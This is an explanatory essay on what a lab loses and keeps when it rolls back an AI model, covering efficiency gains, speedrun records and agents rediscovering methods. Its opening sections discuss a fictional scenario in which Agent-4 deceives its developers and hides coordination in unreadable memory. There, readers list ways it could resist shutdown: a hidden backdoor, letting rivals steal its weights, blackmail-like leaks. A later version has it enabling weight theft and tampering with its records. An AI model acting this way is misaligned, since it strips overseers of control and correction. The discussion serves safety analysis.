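The rollback happens in stages. Copies of Agent-4 coordinate through a shared memory bank in a form people can't read. A committee of company and government officials has the bank locked, and researchers question the isolated copies until they have proof of the deception. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3 as a stopgap, which immediately gives it a working researcher again. To get a model it can trust, the company goes back further, to the pretraining of Agent-2, and from there uses Agent-4's help to train Safer-1 to reason in English that the staff can follow.

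OpenBrain keeps nearly everything apart from the daily use of its best model:

- the chips and data centers
- the staff, including those who worked with Agent-4
- the company's code, some of which had earlier served as training data for Agent-1
- the algorithmic secrets discovered in Agent-4's time
- Agent-3, and the pretrained weights beneath Agent-2
- Agent-4 itself, which has to exist in some form if it is to help

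The multipliers in the table give a rough measure of how much all this matters. Agent-2 made research three times as fast, while Safer-1, which starts from the same pretraining, makes it 20 times as fast. Part of the difference may come from abilities that were latent in Agent-2's base model, but most must come from better training methods, more computing power and whatever Agent-4 contributes. OpenBrain is now slower on new problems, since one that would have taken Agent-4 a week would take Safer-1 three and a half weeks, but it still has the answers to the problems it already solved.

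These numbers come from a fictional scenario, and Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that much of it is guesswork, though they based it on expert interviews and extrapolations of existing trends and rewrote it many times. They wrote the racing ending first, then added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Even in that outcome, OpenBrain has rivals close behind and doesn't give up automated research. It goes on to build further Safer models that overtake Agent-4. The rollback gives the company a more trustworthy starting point but sets it back a few months.

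### Whether Agent-4 would go quietly

Readers have questioned whether OpenBrain could carry out the rollback. One asked the writers why Agent-4, which handles much of the company's computer security, would let anyone lock its memory bank. A member of the team suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but weak at office politics, that the committee might decide out of its sight and act before it could respond, and that an earlier escape attempt would have been very risky. The team member added that if Agent-4 did talk the committee out of the lock, the story would turn into the racing ending.

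The reader still objected that waiting is also risky for a model that expects its developers to shut it down, and that Agent-4 seemed to have safer options than open escape. It could have hidden a way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights and blamed the difficulty of defending against hackers, or leaked damaging facts about the people who wanted to stop it. The reader added that the committee could not easily have acted in secret, because such a lock needs planning, code and tests on systems that Agent-4 was guarding. The team member replied that none of this had happened in the team's war game of the scenario, and he doubted that all three options were low-risk. But he accepted that they were plausible, and called the objection the best the team had received so far.

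If a model helps run the machines a real lab would use for a rollback, it may be able to interfere before the rollback takes effect. The lab would be safer if it prepared the means to roll back in advance, kept them out of the model's reach, and used them as soon as it had serious doubts about the model.

The group behind the scenario later wrote a version in which Agent-4 resists. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) grants that such a model plausibly would not "go down without a fight." In this version, OpenBrain researchers circulate a memo about Agent-4's deceptions at the end of September 2027. In early October, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take its weights and covers their tracks. The American government orders OpenBrain to shut it down only at the end of the month, after a week of tests whose results are unclear because Agent-4 has tampered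 with its own records. The order reaches every copy running at OpenBrain, but the Chinese company DeepCent has had the weights for weeks by then.

DeepCent then becomes wary too and stops its own copies of Agent-4, though it keeps the weights in case it changes its mind. It loses very little by doing this, because its own model has already gained many algorithmic insights from Agent-4 and is now nearly as capable.

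## Recorded algorithmic insights and the cost of retraining

In the AI Futures Project's story, DeepCent loses little by stopping its stolen copies of OpenBrain's Agent-4, because it keeps the algorithmic insights it gained from them. Real labs also collect algorithmic insights, which are findings about how to train or run models that give the same performance with less computing power, or better performance with the same amount. Once someone has written an insight down, it no longer depends on the model that found it, and a lab can use it to rebuild that model.

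### Effective compute

Researchers express the value of better methods as extra computing power. Let C be the physical compute of a training run, meaning the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and let g be the efficiency of the methods, with g = 1 at some starting point. The effective compute is

E = g × C.

Two runs with the same effective compute should produce about equally good models. Suppose a result first took C operations with the starting methods. A lab whose methods now have efficiency g needs only an amount C′ for which g × C′ = C, so

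C′ = C/g.

With methods four times as efficient, a quarter of the operations are enough.

The compute needed to retrain a model lost in a rollback depends on whether the lab has found more efficient training methods since the original run. If that run used compute C at efficiency g₁ and the lab has since reached g₂, training an equally good model takes C × g₁/g₂. For example, if automated research has doubled efficiency in the meantime, the lab needs half the original compute. A lab that has found no improvements needs the full C again. It avoids only repeating the experiments that led to its methods, though those experiments can take more compute than the final training run. If the lab loses its records and falls back to an older, lower efficiency g₀, retraining takes C × g₁/g₀ unless it repeats the research first.

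### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how large g can get. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the fastest run wins. Each record comes with its complete training script, so the next contestant can start from it.

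Training took 45 minutes in June 2024 and under 3 minutes by May 2025. Anyone who then lost every trained copy of the model but kept the script could have retrained it in a fifteenth of the original time. The record has kept falling. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the time stood at 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported 81.2 seconds after dozens of failed experiments. A June post listed by Backlist (2026) reports 77.34 seconds, a thirty-fifth of the original time, for an automated system from the company Recursive.

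The search took far longer than any of these runs, and someone who has the script doesn't need to repeat it. In a second study, published in July, METR (2026) estimated that people had put about 1,650 hours into the records, worth about $250,000 at a junior researcher's wage. The estimate is rough, because it rests on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's guesses about the rest. Both contributors said most of their time went to ideas that failed. One tinkered for about 20 hours before seeing a promising sign. Once an idea worked, writing it up was usually quick.

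The best-known change is an optimizer called Muon. AdamW, the common optimizer described earlier, sets the size of each weight's adjustment separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as one grid of numbers, a matrix. The raw adjustment to such a matrix is usually strong along a few directions and weak along the others. Muon evens this out by repeatedly applying

x → a·x + b·x³ + c·x⁵

to the strength x of each direction, which brings most of them fairly close to 1. In the code that Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reproduces, a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. The core of the most successful insight in the contest therefore fits on one line.

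Other changes were less original. The twelfth record came from switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, which made training 30 percent faster. The library is for attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the words before it. Many later gains were smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes, none of which saved more than about four seconds. One of the largest savings came from varying how many examples the model processes per step.

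Muon has also worked at much larger scale, in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Several other speedrun changes also work outside the contest. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who used many of them to train a model that outperforms the largest GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares training curves for models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights and finds similar gains, slightly larger for the small model. Both are far smaller than a model like K2-Horizon, which has about 3,000 times as many weights as the contest's model. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, doesn't expect all of its improvements to scale.

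### How much efficiency improves in a year

The speedrun's 31-fold improvement in 22 months equals more than sixfold a year, but much of it came from adopting or adapting existing techniques. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to techniques taken directly from papers or libraries, a further 3.0-fold to adaptations of existing work, and 1.6-fold to new inventions. Gundlach therefore spreads the improvement over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. He also estimates that nearly all of it came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips contributed a factor of only about 1.1, so training time is a good proxy for compute here.

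The contest fixes the size of the model and the data, so it leaves out some of the ways labs save compute. When Gundlach adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, his estimate rises to 2.2-fold a year. He compares this with a figure of 2.8 from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho and colleagues.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed for the same result a year later |
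|---|---|---|
| Speedrun methods, with model size and data fixed | 1.6-fold | 62% |
| The same, with an allowance for data | 2.2-fold | 45% |
| Language models generally, from Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 36% |

Karpathy's figure looks similar but measures cost in dollars. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and he now gets a better model for about $73, so the cost has fallen roughly 2.5-fold a year. Part of that decline comes from cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024, and excluding that drop reduces Karpathy's figure to about 1.8-fold a year.

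Scale makes the estimates harder to compare. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress*, Gundlach and his coauthors tested algorithms from 2012 to 2023 and found that most helped about equally at every scale. The few that helped more as compute grew account for the largest gains. METR names two of these, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the Chinchilla rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training text.

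A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose a method's advantage grows with compute as

g(C) = (C/C₀)^0.1,

where C₀ is the size of a small test run and the exponent is an arbitrary choice for illustration. The test shows no benefit at all, since g = 1. In a run a thousand times larger, the same method halves the compute needed, and in one a million times larger it cuts it to a quarter. Gundlach found no method in the speedrun that clearly behaves like this, which may explain why his estimate is lower than Ho and colleagues'.

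For a frontier model, 1.6-fold a year is therefore probably too low. A gain of two- to threefold seems more plausible, but none of these sources measures the private methods of a leading lab. If the gain is 2.8-fold a year and a lab keeps its new methods, it can retrain a year-old model with about a third of the original compute, and a two-year-old model with about an eighth.

### How AI agents find new methods

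AI agents now do some of this research. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes changes to a training program, writes the code and learns from the results. In their version of the speedrun, the model proposed 80 ideas per round for ten rounds, and the system gave each 25 minutes of training. From the second round on, some proposals combined ideas that had beaten the starting program, while others had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share that built on earlier successes grew over time.

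This execution-guided search cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. The best solution combined changes to the model's design, new settings and an average over recent versions of the weights. It was still much slower than the best human script, which took 2.1 minutes. Of the three models Si and colleagues tried, only Claude Opus 4.5 produced results that kept improving over many rounds.

Newer agents do better, and some have set records. Prime Intellect also runs a speedrun in which agents may change little besides the optimizer and its settings, and the score is the number of training steps. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930 in two weeks. This took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 processor-hours, an average of 1.4 processor-hours per run. Using the winning recipe once therefore takes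 roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to find it.

A later comparison gives a rough idea of how far a rollback would set back a lab without such a recipe. Prime Intellect ran 18 models on the same task without internet access, starting from 3,290 steps, when the best human result was 2,600. After 24 hours, Claude Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, closing 41 percent of the gap, and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 3,180, closing 16 percent. A lab that went back from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and lost its notes would find improvements much more slowly. If it kept Fable 5's script, Opus 4.8 could start from 3,010 steps. Results vary a lot between runs, so the exact percentages mean little. Prime Intellect also notes that no model found a fundamentally new method and that nearly all of them found the same winning ideas.

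### How short a record can be

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) measured how much of an agent's research a very short note can pass on. One agent, the explorer, received a starting program and improved a model over up to several hundred attempts. A second agent read the full history and summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third, the reproducer, received this note, the training data and the starting program, but none of the explorer's code.

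Across eight tasks, including image recognition and language modeling, the researchers tested notes from 41 points at which the explorer had set a new best score. At 38 of them, the reproducer beat the explorer's result or came within 5 percent of it. Without a note, it did only as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the notes did convey useful information.

The language model's strategy departed from the standard settings in about thirty ways, but a 16-token note was enough to match the result. The note named choices such as the number of layers, Muon and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes per step). An 8-token note had no room for the batch size and two other choices, and performance fell sharply.

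In the language of information theory, a note of B tokens from a vocabulary of V possible tokens carries at most

B × log₂ V bits.

For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 530 bits, or 66 bytes. The weights of OPT-175B take up about five billion times as much space. A lab might be able to find and delete every copy of a large weights file, but a recipe this short could survive in a chat message or in somebody's memory.

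The notes can be so short because the reproducer's training already covered much of what it needs. The name "Muon" is enough for a model trained on text about it, but a model trained before Muon existed would need an explanation, as would any model if the method were a new discovery that the lab had kept secret. This could matter after a rollback, because the restored checkpoint may be older than the methods it has to use. Bertran and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus, in every role, so they didn't test whether a weaker model could use the notes. The older agents in Zhao and colleagues' experiments often failed to carry out known improvements even with detailed hints. For an older or weaker model, pseudocode or the original program would be a safer record, and either is still tiny compared with the weights.

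When Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each attempt had beaten its best so far, it did about as well as when they gave it exact scores. A log that lists only which changes helped may therefore be nearly as useful as one with full measurements.

### Where recorded methods fail

Some methods help only the model they were found on. METR let recent agents spend up to $10,000 each on improving the speedrun script. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of those gains, and he described most of the agents' changes as adjustments to settings that are "less useful for helping out on other models." For instance, GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the contest's target, which means nothing outside the contest. Similarly, one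 of Wen and colleagues' best methods barely helped a production model.

Si and colleagues found another method that may not work in other settings. In a separate experiment, their system raised a small model's accuracy at mathematics from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, partly by removing two standard safeguards from the reinforcement learning algorithm. They claim only that this works in "this particular experiment setup."

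After a rollback, a lab that wants the same model back can reuse the design, data and machines its old settings were tuned for, so those settings still work. Narrow tuning becomes an obstacle when the lab changes the design, data or machines, for example by starting from a different base model because it no longer trusts the old one.

Knowing why each part of a training recipe works helps when the recipe changes. In Prime Intellect's comparison, the model Kimi K3 introduced a new way of normalizing the updates, then removed two earlier improvements after finding that they had become useless. Claude Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting that had brought no benefit under an earlier recipe. Someone who has only the final list of settings can't tell which ones depend on each other and has to test them again after every major change.

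A script can also be misleading about what it does. For months, the speedrun's code contained a setting for the size of the attention window that the compiled program ignored. The human contestants missed this until an AI system called Station discovered it. Anyone who copied the script in the meantime would still have got a fast run, but might have wrongly credited the setting for the speed.

Records of failure need more care. As Prime Intellect points out, a failed test shows only that an idea didn't work with that recipe. Some of the weaker models dropped good ideas after a single unlucky run, or because their own code had crashed. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful technique because of bugs it had introduced. If a lab records such a result as "doesn't work," the restored model may avoid a method it needs.

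Recorded successes can also be wrong. When METR reran the solutions of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their apparent gains turned out to be random variation. Repeating a run is easy when it takes a minute and a half, but METR notes that for a frontier model, finding out whether a new pretraining method works may cost millions of dollars in computing. The log of the lost model's own training run is therefore especially valuable for rebuilding the model, because it shows that the methods worked together at full size.

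## How knowing that a capability is achievable speeds its rediscovery

Suppose a lab deletes its scripts, logs and notes along with the newer weights. Its researchers still remember that the model existed and roughly what it could do, and this alone makes them more likely to build it again. Many of them will remember more. A lab can know three different things about a capability it has given up:

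- that the capability is possible
- which approaches to it failed
- how the successful approach works

The fact that a capability is achievable is harder to keep secret than the failed attempts or the successful method, because a product announcement is enough to spread it worldwide. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so the failures mostly stay in logs and memories. The successful method may fit into a script or a short note, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiments.

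### A search among ten approaches

Imagine that a lab can think of ten approaches to a capability. All cost the same to try, at most one works, and the researchers have no reason to prefer any of them. They put the chance that any of the ten works at 20 percent, so the first attempt has a 2 percent chance of success. If it fails, fewer candidates remain, which raises the chance for each, but the lab also has more reason to doubt that any of them works. These effects nearly cancel. With n approaches, a starting chance p that one of them works, and k failures so far, the next attempt succeeds with probability

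q = p / (n − p·k).

If another lab has already achieved the capability with one of the ten approaches, then p = 1 and every failure brings the researchers noticeably closer to finding the one that works.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt works, success in doubt | Chance that the next attempt works, success certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 100% |

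Whether a 2 percent chance is enough depends on how much success is worth compared with the cost of an attempt. If success is worth V and an attempt costs c, the next attempt is worth making only when its chance of success, q, is greater than c/V. A lab that values success at 20 times the cost of an attempt therefore needs a chance of more than 5 percent. If it doesn't know whether success is possible, it never starts, because the chance stays below 5 percent however many approaches fail. Once it knows that success is possible, it keeps trying until it finds the approach that works. The result is the same for the search as a whole. Without knowing that success is possible, the lab would pay for 9.1 attempts on average for a 20 percent chance of something worth 20 attempts. With that knowledge, it pays for 5.5 attempts on average and always succeeds.

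Knowing that a capability is achievable affects only a lab's decision to search for it. A lab that would search even with a 1 percent chance of success tries the approaches one after another whether or not it knows that one works, and knowing does not help it find the working one sooner. How much an announcement speeds up a competitor therefore depends on how doubtful the competitor was beforehand and how badly it wanted the capability.

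A list of failed approaches shortens the search. If the lab knows that one approach works and that five others don't, it needs three attempts on average instead of 5.5. Each failure listed saves half an attempt, and more if the failed approaches were the expensive ones. Knowing which approach works reduces the number to one. But for a lab that still doubts whether any approach works, the same list is discouraging, because five failures lower the chance that one does from 20 to 11 percent.

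Real lists of dead ends contain mistakes. In Prime Intellect's comparison of 18 models on the optimizer speedrun, Claude Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, so it began to pair changes that each made training worse on their own, and some of the pairs helped. A log of single changes would have listed both changes in a helpful pair as failures. If everything not on the list fails, a lab that knows the capability is possible can infer that the list is wrong and recheck it, whereas a lab in doubt would probably conclude that the capability can't be achieved.

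After a rollback, the lab's staff know not only that the capability is achievable but also how many chips, how many months and what skills it took. If only four of the ten approaches are feasible with those resources, the first attempt has a 25 percent chance of success. Outsiders who read an announcement usually have to guess what resources the lab used.

### Other labs after GPT-3

OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. It used a familiar design at a much larger scale than its predecessor, and it drew most attention for how much the extra scale alone could achieve. Seven months later, DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and published OPT-175B two years after GPT-3's release, by which time better hardware had made the training run far cheaper.

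These intervals don't show how long the others would have taken if GPT-3 had stayed secret. In 2022, a researcher who had traced the spread of such models guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at both DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent interval of one to 18 months. A DeepMind employee had told him that the Gopher team was already scaling up its models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 gave the effort more internal support. Someone who had trained large models elsewhere thought that GPT-3 had moved other labs in this direction about a year early. The researcher used that remark and the trend in training compute to estimate that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months sooner than people in the field would have expected.

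He couldn't isolate what had caused the acceleration. GPT-3 had probably finished training by October 2019, seven months before the paper, so people at rival labs may have heard about it early. The paper then described GPT-3's design and training. Public excitement came later still, when people using OpenAI's online service began to post examples of what GPT-3 could do. Any or all of these could account for the six months. The estimate therefore combines the effect of knowing that the result was possible with the effect of knowing a good deal about how to get it.

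DeepMind resembles the lab in the example that would have searched anyway, which is one reason to expect a small effect there. Google seems to have paid less attention to scaling before GPT-3 and had more to learn from it. A lab that reverts its own model had already decided that the capability was worth the cost. It reverted because of the danger, so its researchers will have little doubt that a second attempt would succeed.

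### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which made it much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. OpenAI described its method in general terms, saying it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, and published curves showing that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not release the algorithm, the training problems or its method of scoring answers, and it hid the full reasoning from users except in a few examples.

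On November 20, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a similar model. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, it released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 scored about as well as o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. The training method was simpler than many outsiders had guessed. DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct final answers, using the algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same problem. The paper also listed two approaches that had not worked for the company. One used a separate model to score each step of the reasoning, and the other borrowed a tree search from programs that play board games.

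Others could then move much faster. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model on a number puzzle, for less than $30 of computing. That is a far easier task than matching o1, so the two intervals aren't directly comparable. But the Berkeley group, unlike DeepSeek, didn't have to work out which of several plausible training schemes to use.

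It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's speed came from o1. The company had published its group-based algorithm in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it was already working in this direction and the whole project took longer than 130 days. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Still, the case shows that a lab with the right skills and a rough idea of the approach can reproduce a capability within months, even if the first lab to achieve it doesn't publish its method.

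### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb, the most famous rediscovery of this kind, has the same weakness as evidence. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, but they also knew a great deal about how to make one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. The American government had also published an official account of the project in August 1945, which described the main ways to produce the necessary uranium and plutonium.

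Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project a year or two. There is no comparable estimate for the effect of Hiroshima, but the order of events offers some evidence. Soviet intelligence had reported on British and American bomb research since 1941, yet the Soviet project remained small until August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when Stalin's government put it under a special committee with enormous resources. This suggests that knowing a bomb worked justified an expense that reports about methods had not. But Hiroshima also gave Stalin a much stronger motive, and the end of the war freed people and materials, so the expansion can't be attributed to that knowledge alone.

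The Soviet atomic bomb project took four years even with good information from stolen designs, and much of that time went to finding uranium and building plants to produce plutonium. An AI lab that rolls back a model usually still has its data centers, so it doesn't have to repeat the equivalent work.

### Known improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun

Historical cases can't separate the kinds of knowledge, but an experiment can supply one and withhold another. Zhao and colleagues did this with the NanoGPT speedrun, whose public scripts give each record's exact method. They took the first 21 records and made a task of each step from one to the next, leaving out one whose gain came only from a software upgrade. In each of the 19 tasks, an AI agent received the script of the old record and tried to match the speed of the new one. The score is the share of the speedup that the agent recovers,

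(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new),

where each t is a training time. An agent that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches the human record scores 1.

The agents worked either without help or with hints in up to three forms: pseudocode for the change, a prose description of it, and a short imitation of a research paper. Zhao and colleagues tested four models from early 2025 with five search procedures, which differed in how an agent branched out from earlier attempts and whether it spent time repairing broken code. They repeated everything three times, for a total of 6,840 runs of about ten hours each.

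Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 percent of the speedup on average. With pseudocode, OpenAI's o3-mini, the best of the four, recovered 40 to 43 percent, depending on the search procedure. It recovered 16 to 26 percent with prose and 12 to 25 percent with the imitation papers. Its best result with all three hints together was 46 percent. Pseudocode thus roughly doubled what an agent could recover without hints, but still left more than half of the known speedup unrecovered.

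The agents' main difficulty was turning a correct description into working code. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. Without a hint, it often left the script unchanged, which did no harm. The record that relied on FlexAttention, the software library mentioned earlier, was especially hard. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the library was missing from the models' training data, so they added an explanation of it with examples. With this addition, o3-mini's score on that record fell from 10 to 6 percent. This suggests that putting documentation in the prompt may not make up for knowledge that an older checkpoint lacks, at least with models of that generation.

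In a further experiment, the agents had to build on their own work. o3-mini started from the original script with all the hints and recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup. When it attempted the next record from its own imperfect script, it recovered only about 20 percent, compared with 60 percent on the same step when it started from the correct human script. At the third step it recovered nothing. A lab that has kept its final script doesn't have to retrace the steps, but a lab that has only descriptions of the improvements has to get nearly every one right before it can go on to the next.

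### Agents that replicate papers in 2026

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on a wider range of research. They chose 100 papers from a leading 2025 machine-learning conference and asked four agents to reproduce one result from each. The agents received the paper, everything its researchers had released, and the number to reproduce. For a paper on tuning image-recognition models, that number was an accuracy of 79.42 percent on a set of satellite photographs. The agents therefore knew that the result was possible, or at least that someone had reported it.

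Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers by what was available. The groups happen to resemble three situations a lab may be in after reverting a model.

| What the agent has besides the paper | Comparable situation for a lab | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | The lab kept a copy of the later weights | 41% |
| Code and data | It deleted the weights only | 27% |
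| Data | It deleted the weights and the code | 15% |

The success rates understate how far the agents got. When they had code and data but no weights, the two best agents reached at least a partial result on about two-thirds of the papers. The groups also contain different papers, so missing files may not explain the whole difference between them. None of the four agents ran on the strongest models of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best when there was no code.

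The figure of 41 percent for cases where the agents had everything looks low beside the near-perfect results of recent models on CORE-Bench, an older test of rerunning released code, but CORE-Bench is easier because it includes only papers whose code is known to run. Salunkhe and colleagues gave the agents no prepared environment, so the agents had to install old software, resolve version conflicts and plan their use of the processors. A lab that returns to its own code on its own machines would have an easier time.

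More computing time wouldn't have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29 percent of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against figures in the paper. In the example with ten approaches, a lab that is certain of success keeps searching until it finds the answer. These agents were close to certain and still stopped early. People may do better, though the comparison is loose. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running 2019 project in which a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 percent) without using the original code.

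Papers are harder to work from than a lab's own records because they leave out so much. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper as a lossy compression of the work behind it. Whoever repeats the experiment has to guess the missing details and test those guesses. Falck and colleagues found that a model can learn this skill. They removed results figures from 100 well-known papers, which gave them 310 tasks, and asked an agent to recreate each figure within an hour on a fraction of one processor. If the original experiment was too large, the agent had to design a smaller one that tested the same claim.

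Reinforcement learning on 242 of these tasks turned a model of 27 billion weights into an agent called Faraday, which reasons about the experiment and leaves the programming to GPT-5.5. On tasks from scientific fields that it had not trained on, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone in 60 percent of cases. Its average advantage was modest, at 6 percent over Opus 4.8 and 8 percent over GPT-5.5. The judge also ran on GPT-5.5, although human experts broadly agreed with its rankings. The model directing the work was far smaller than the one writing the code, so a lab that has gone back to a weaker model could train it in the same way to reconstruct lost methods from papers and notes, and have it direct any coding agent on the market.

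### Agents that know only that a better method exists

Prime Intellect's comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing that a better method exists, because the agents knew this but didn't know what the method was and couldn't look it up. Prime Intellect let the promising runs continue past the first 24 hours, and those runs further narrowed the gap between the starting recipe (3,290 steps) and the best human result (2,600).

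| Model | Best result (steps) | Share of the gap closed | Running time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The best agent recovered four-fifths of an improvement in under nine days without being given the method. The strongest models of 2026 can clearly do far more without hints than those Zhao and colleagues tested, although the percentages aren't directly comparable because this version of the speedrun has different rules. Prime Intellect also mentions a less impressive result from the company Intology, which tested agents on a similar problem. They regained less than a tenth of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days.

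The agents also started with some knowledge of the method, since all the winning ingredients resembled published ideas that the models could have learned in training. In an earlier experiment in May, Prime Intellect let GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the public records, and both beat the human baseline. When it then required every idea to be new, so that the agents could no longer recombine known techniques, neither could improve on the baseline. The agents were better at rediscovering methods than inventing them. A lab rebuilding a lost model mostly needs rediscovery, provided the lost methods were close to published ones. If automated research had produced something truly new and the lab had deleted every trace of it, these agents would probably have struggled to find it again.

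In a small example from the same experiment, Opus 4.7 gave up after about 47 hours, declaring its options exhausted, and resumed only when a person told it to continue. It stopped several times in that first session. After one restart, it rechecked the public records and found a variant of the Muon optimizer that it had missed, which became part of that session's 3,100-step recipe. In a later session, it reached 2,930 steps. Being told at the start that 2,930 steps was attainable would have given it good reason to keep going, though it also needed the new idea.

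None of these experiments includes a comparison group that didn't know a better method existed, so they can't show how much that knowledge helped. Researchers could run a cleaner test with the tasks in *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), which keeps the data, tests and older methods from five published papers but removes the new method that each paper proposed. They could give these tasks to two groups of agents and tell only one group that someone had already beaten the older methods, and by how much.

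Such a test would need agents that had not read about the later results in training. METR raises this problem for the speedrun, where an agent that has learned about later records will look better at research than it is. In a rollback, this lack of knowledge helps the lab at first, because a checkpoint from before the breakthrough may judge the capability to be out of reach or stop looking too soon. But the lab's staff can undo this by adding one sentence to the prompt saying that the capability is achievable.

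## Code, tools and scaffolds that work with an earlier model

A lab can give a restored checkpoint as little as a sentence in the prompt, or it can also supply the tools, stored notes, tests and other software that its researchers and the later model have built up. Reverting the weights leaves this software in place, and some of what looked like the later model's ability may have come from it.

### Weights and scaffold

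Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, describe an AI system as a pair

S = (W, C),

where W is the weights and C the scaffold. Suppose a lab begins with an earlier model in the scaffold of its day, (W₀, C₀), and works its way to (W₁, C₁). Reverting the weights doesn't take the lab back to (W₀, C₀). It produces (W₀, C₁), a combination that may never have run before. If P(W, C) is the system's score on some task, the lab's total gain splits into two parts:

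P(W₁, C₁) − P(W₀, C₀) = [P(W₁, C₁) − P(W₀, C₁)] + [P(W₀, C₁) − P(W₀, C₀)].

The rollback removes the first part and leaves the second. In Hebbar and colleagues' experiment with Chinese criminal cases, the second part made up about two-thirds of the gain. Much of that part came from an ordinary text classifier, which sorts cases by the short sequences of characters they contain. Once written, the classifier runs without a language model, so a rollback doesn't affect it.

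### What the scaffold contains

*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can edit five parts of its scaffold: the system prompt, the memory, the built-in tools, the skills (written instructions for particular kinds of work) and any outside tools it can reach through a standard interface. Edits take effect at once and need no training, but the model must reread the added material with every request. An older model that can take in less text at a time may not be able to use all of it.

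A lab's C also includes its training code, which it needs to rebuild the weights, and its inference code, which runs the model. Inference code usually works with any weights of the same design, so a lab that returns to an earlier checkpoint of the same model keeps the savings it has made on the cost of each answer.

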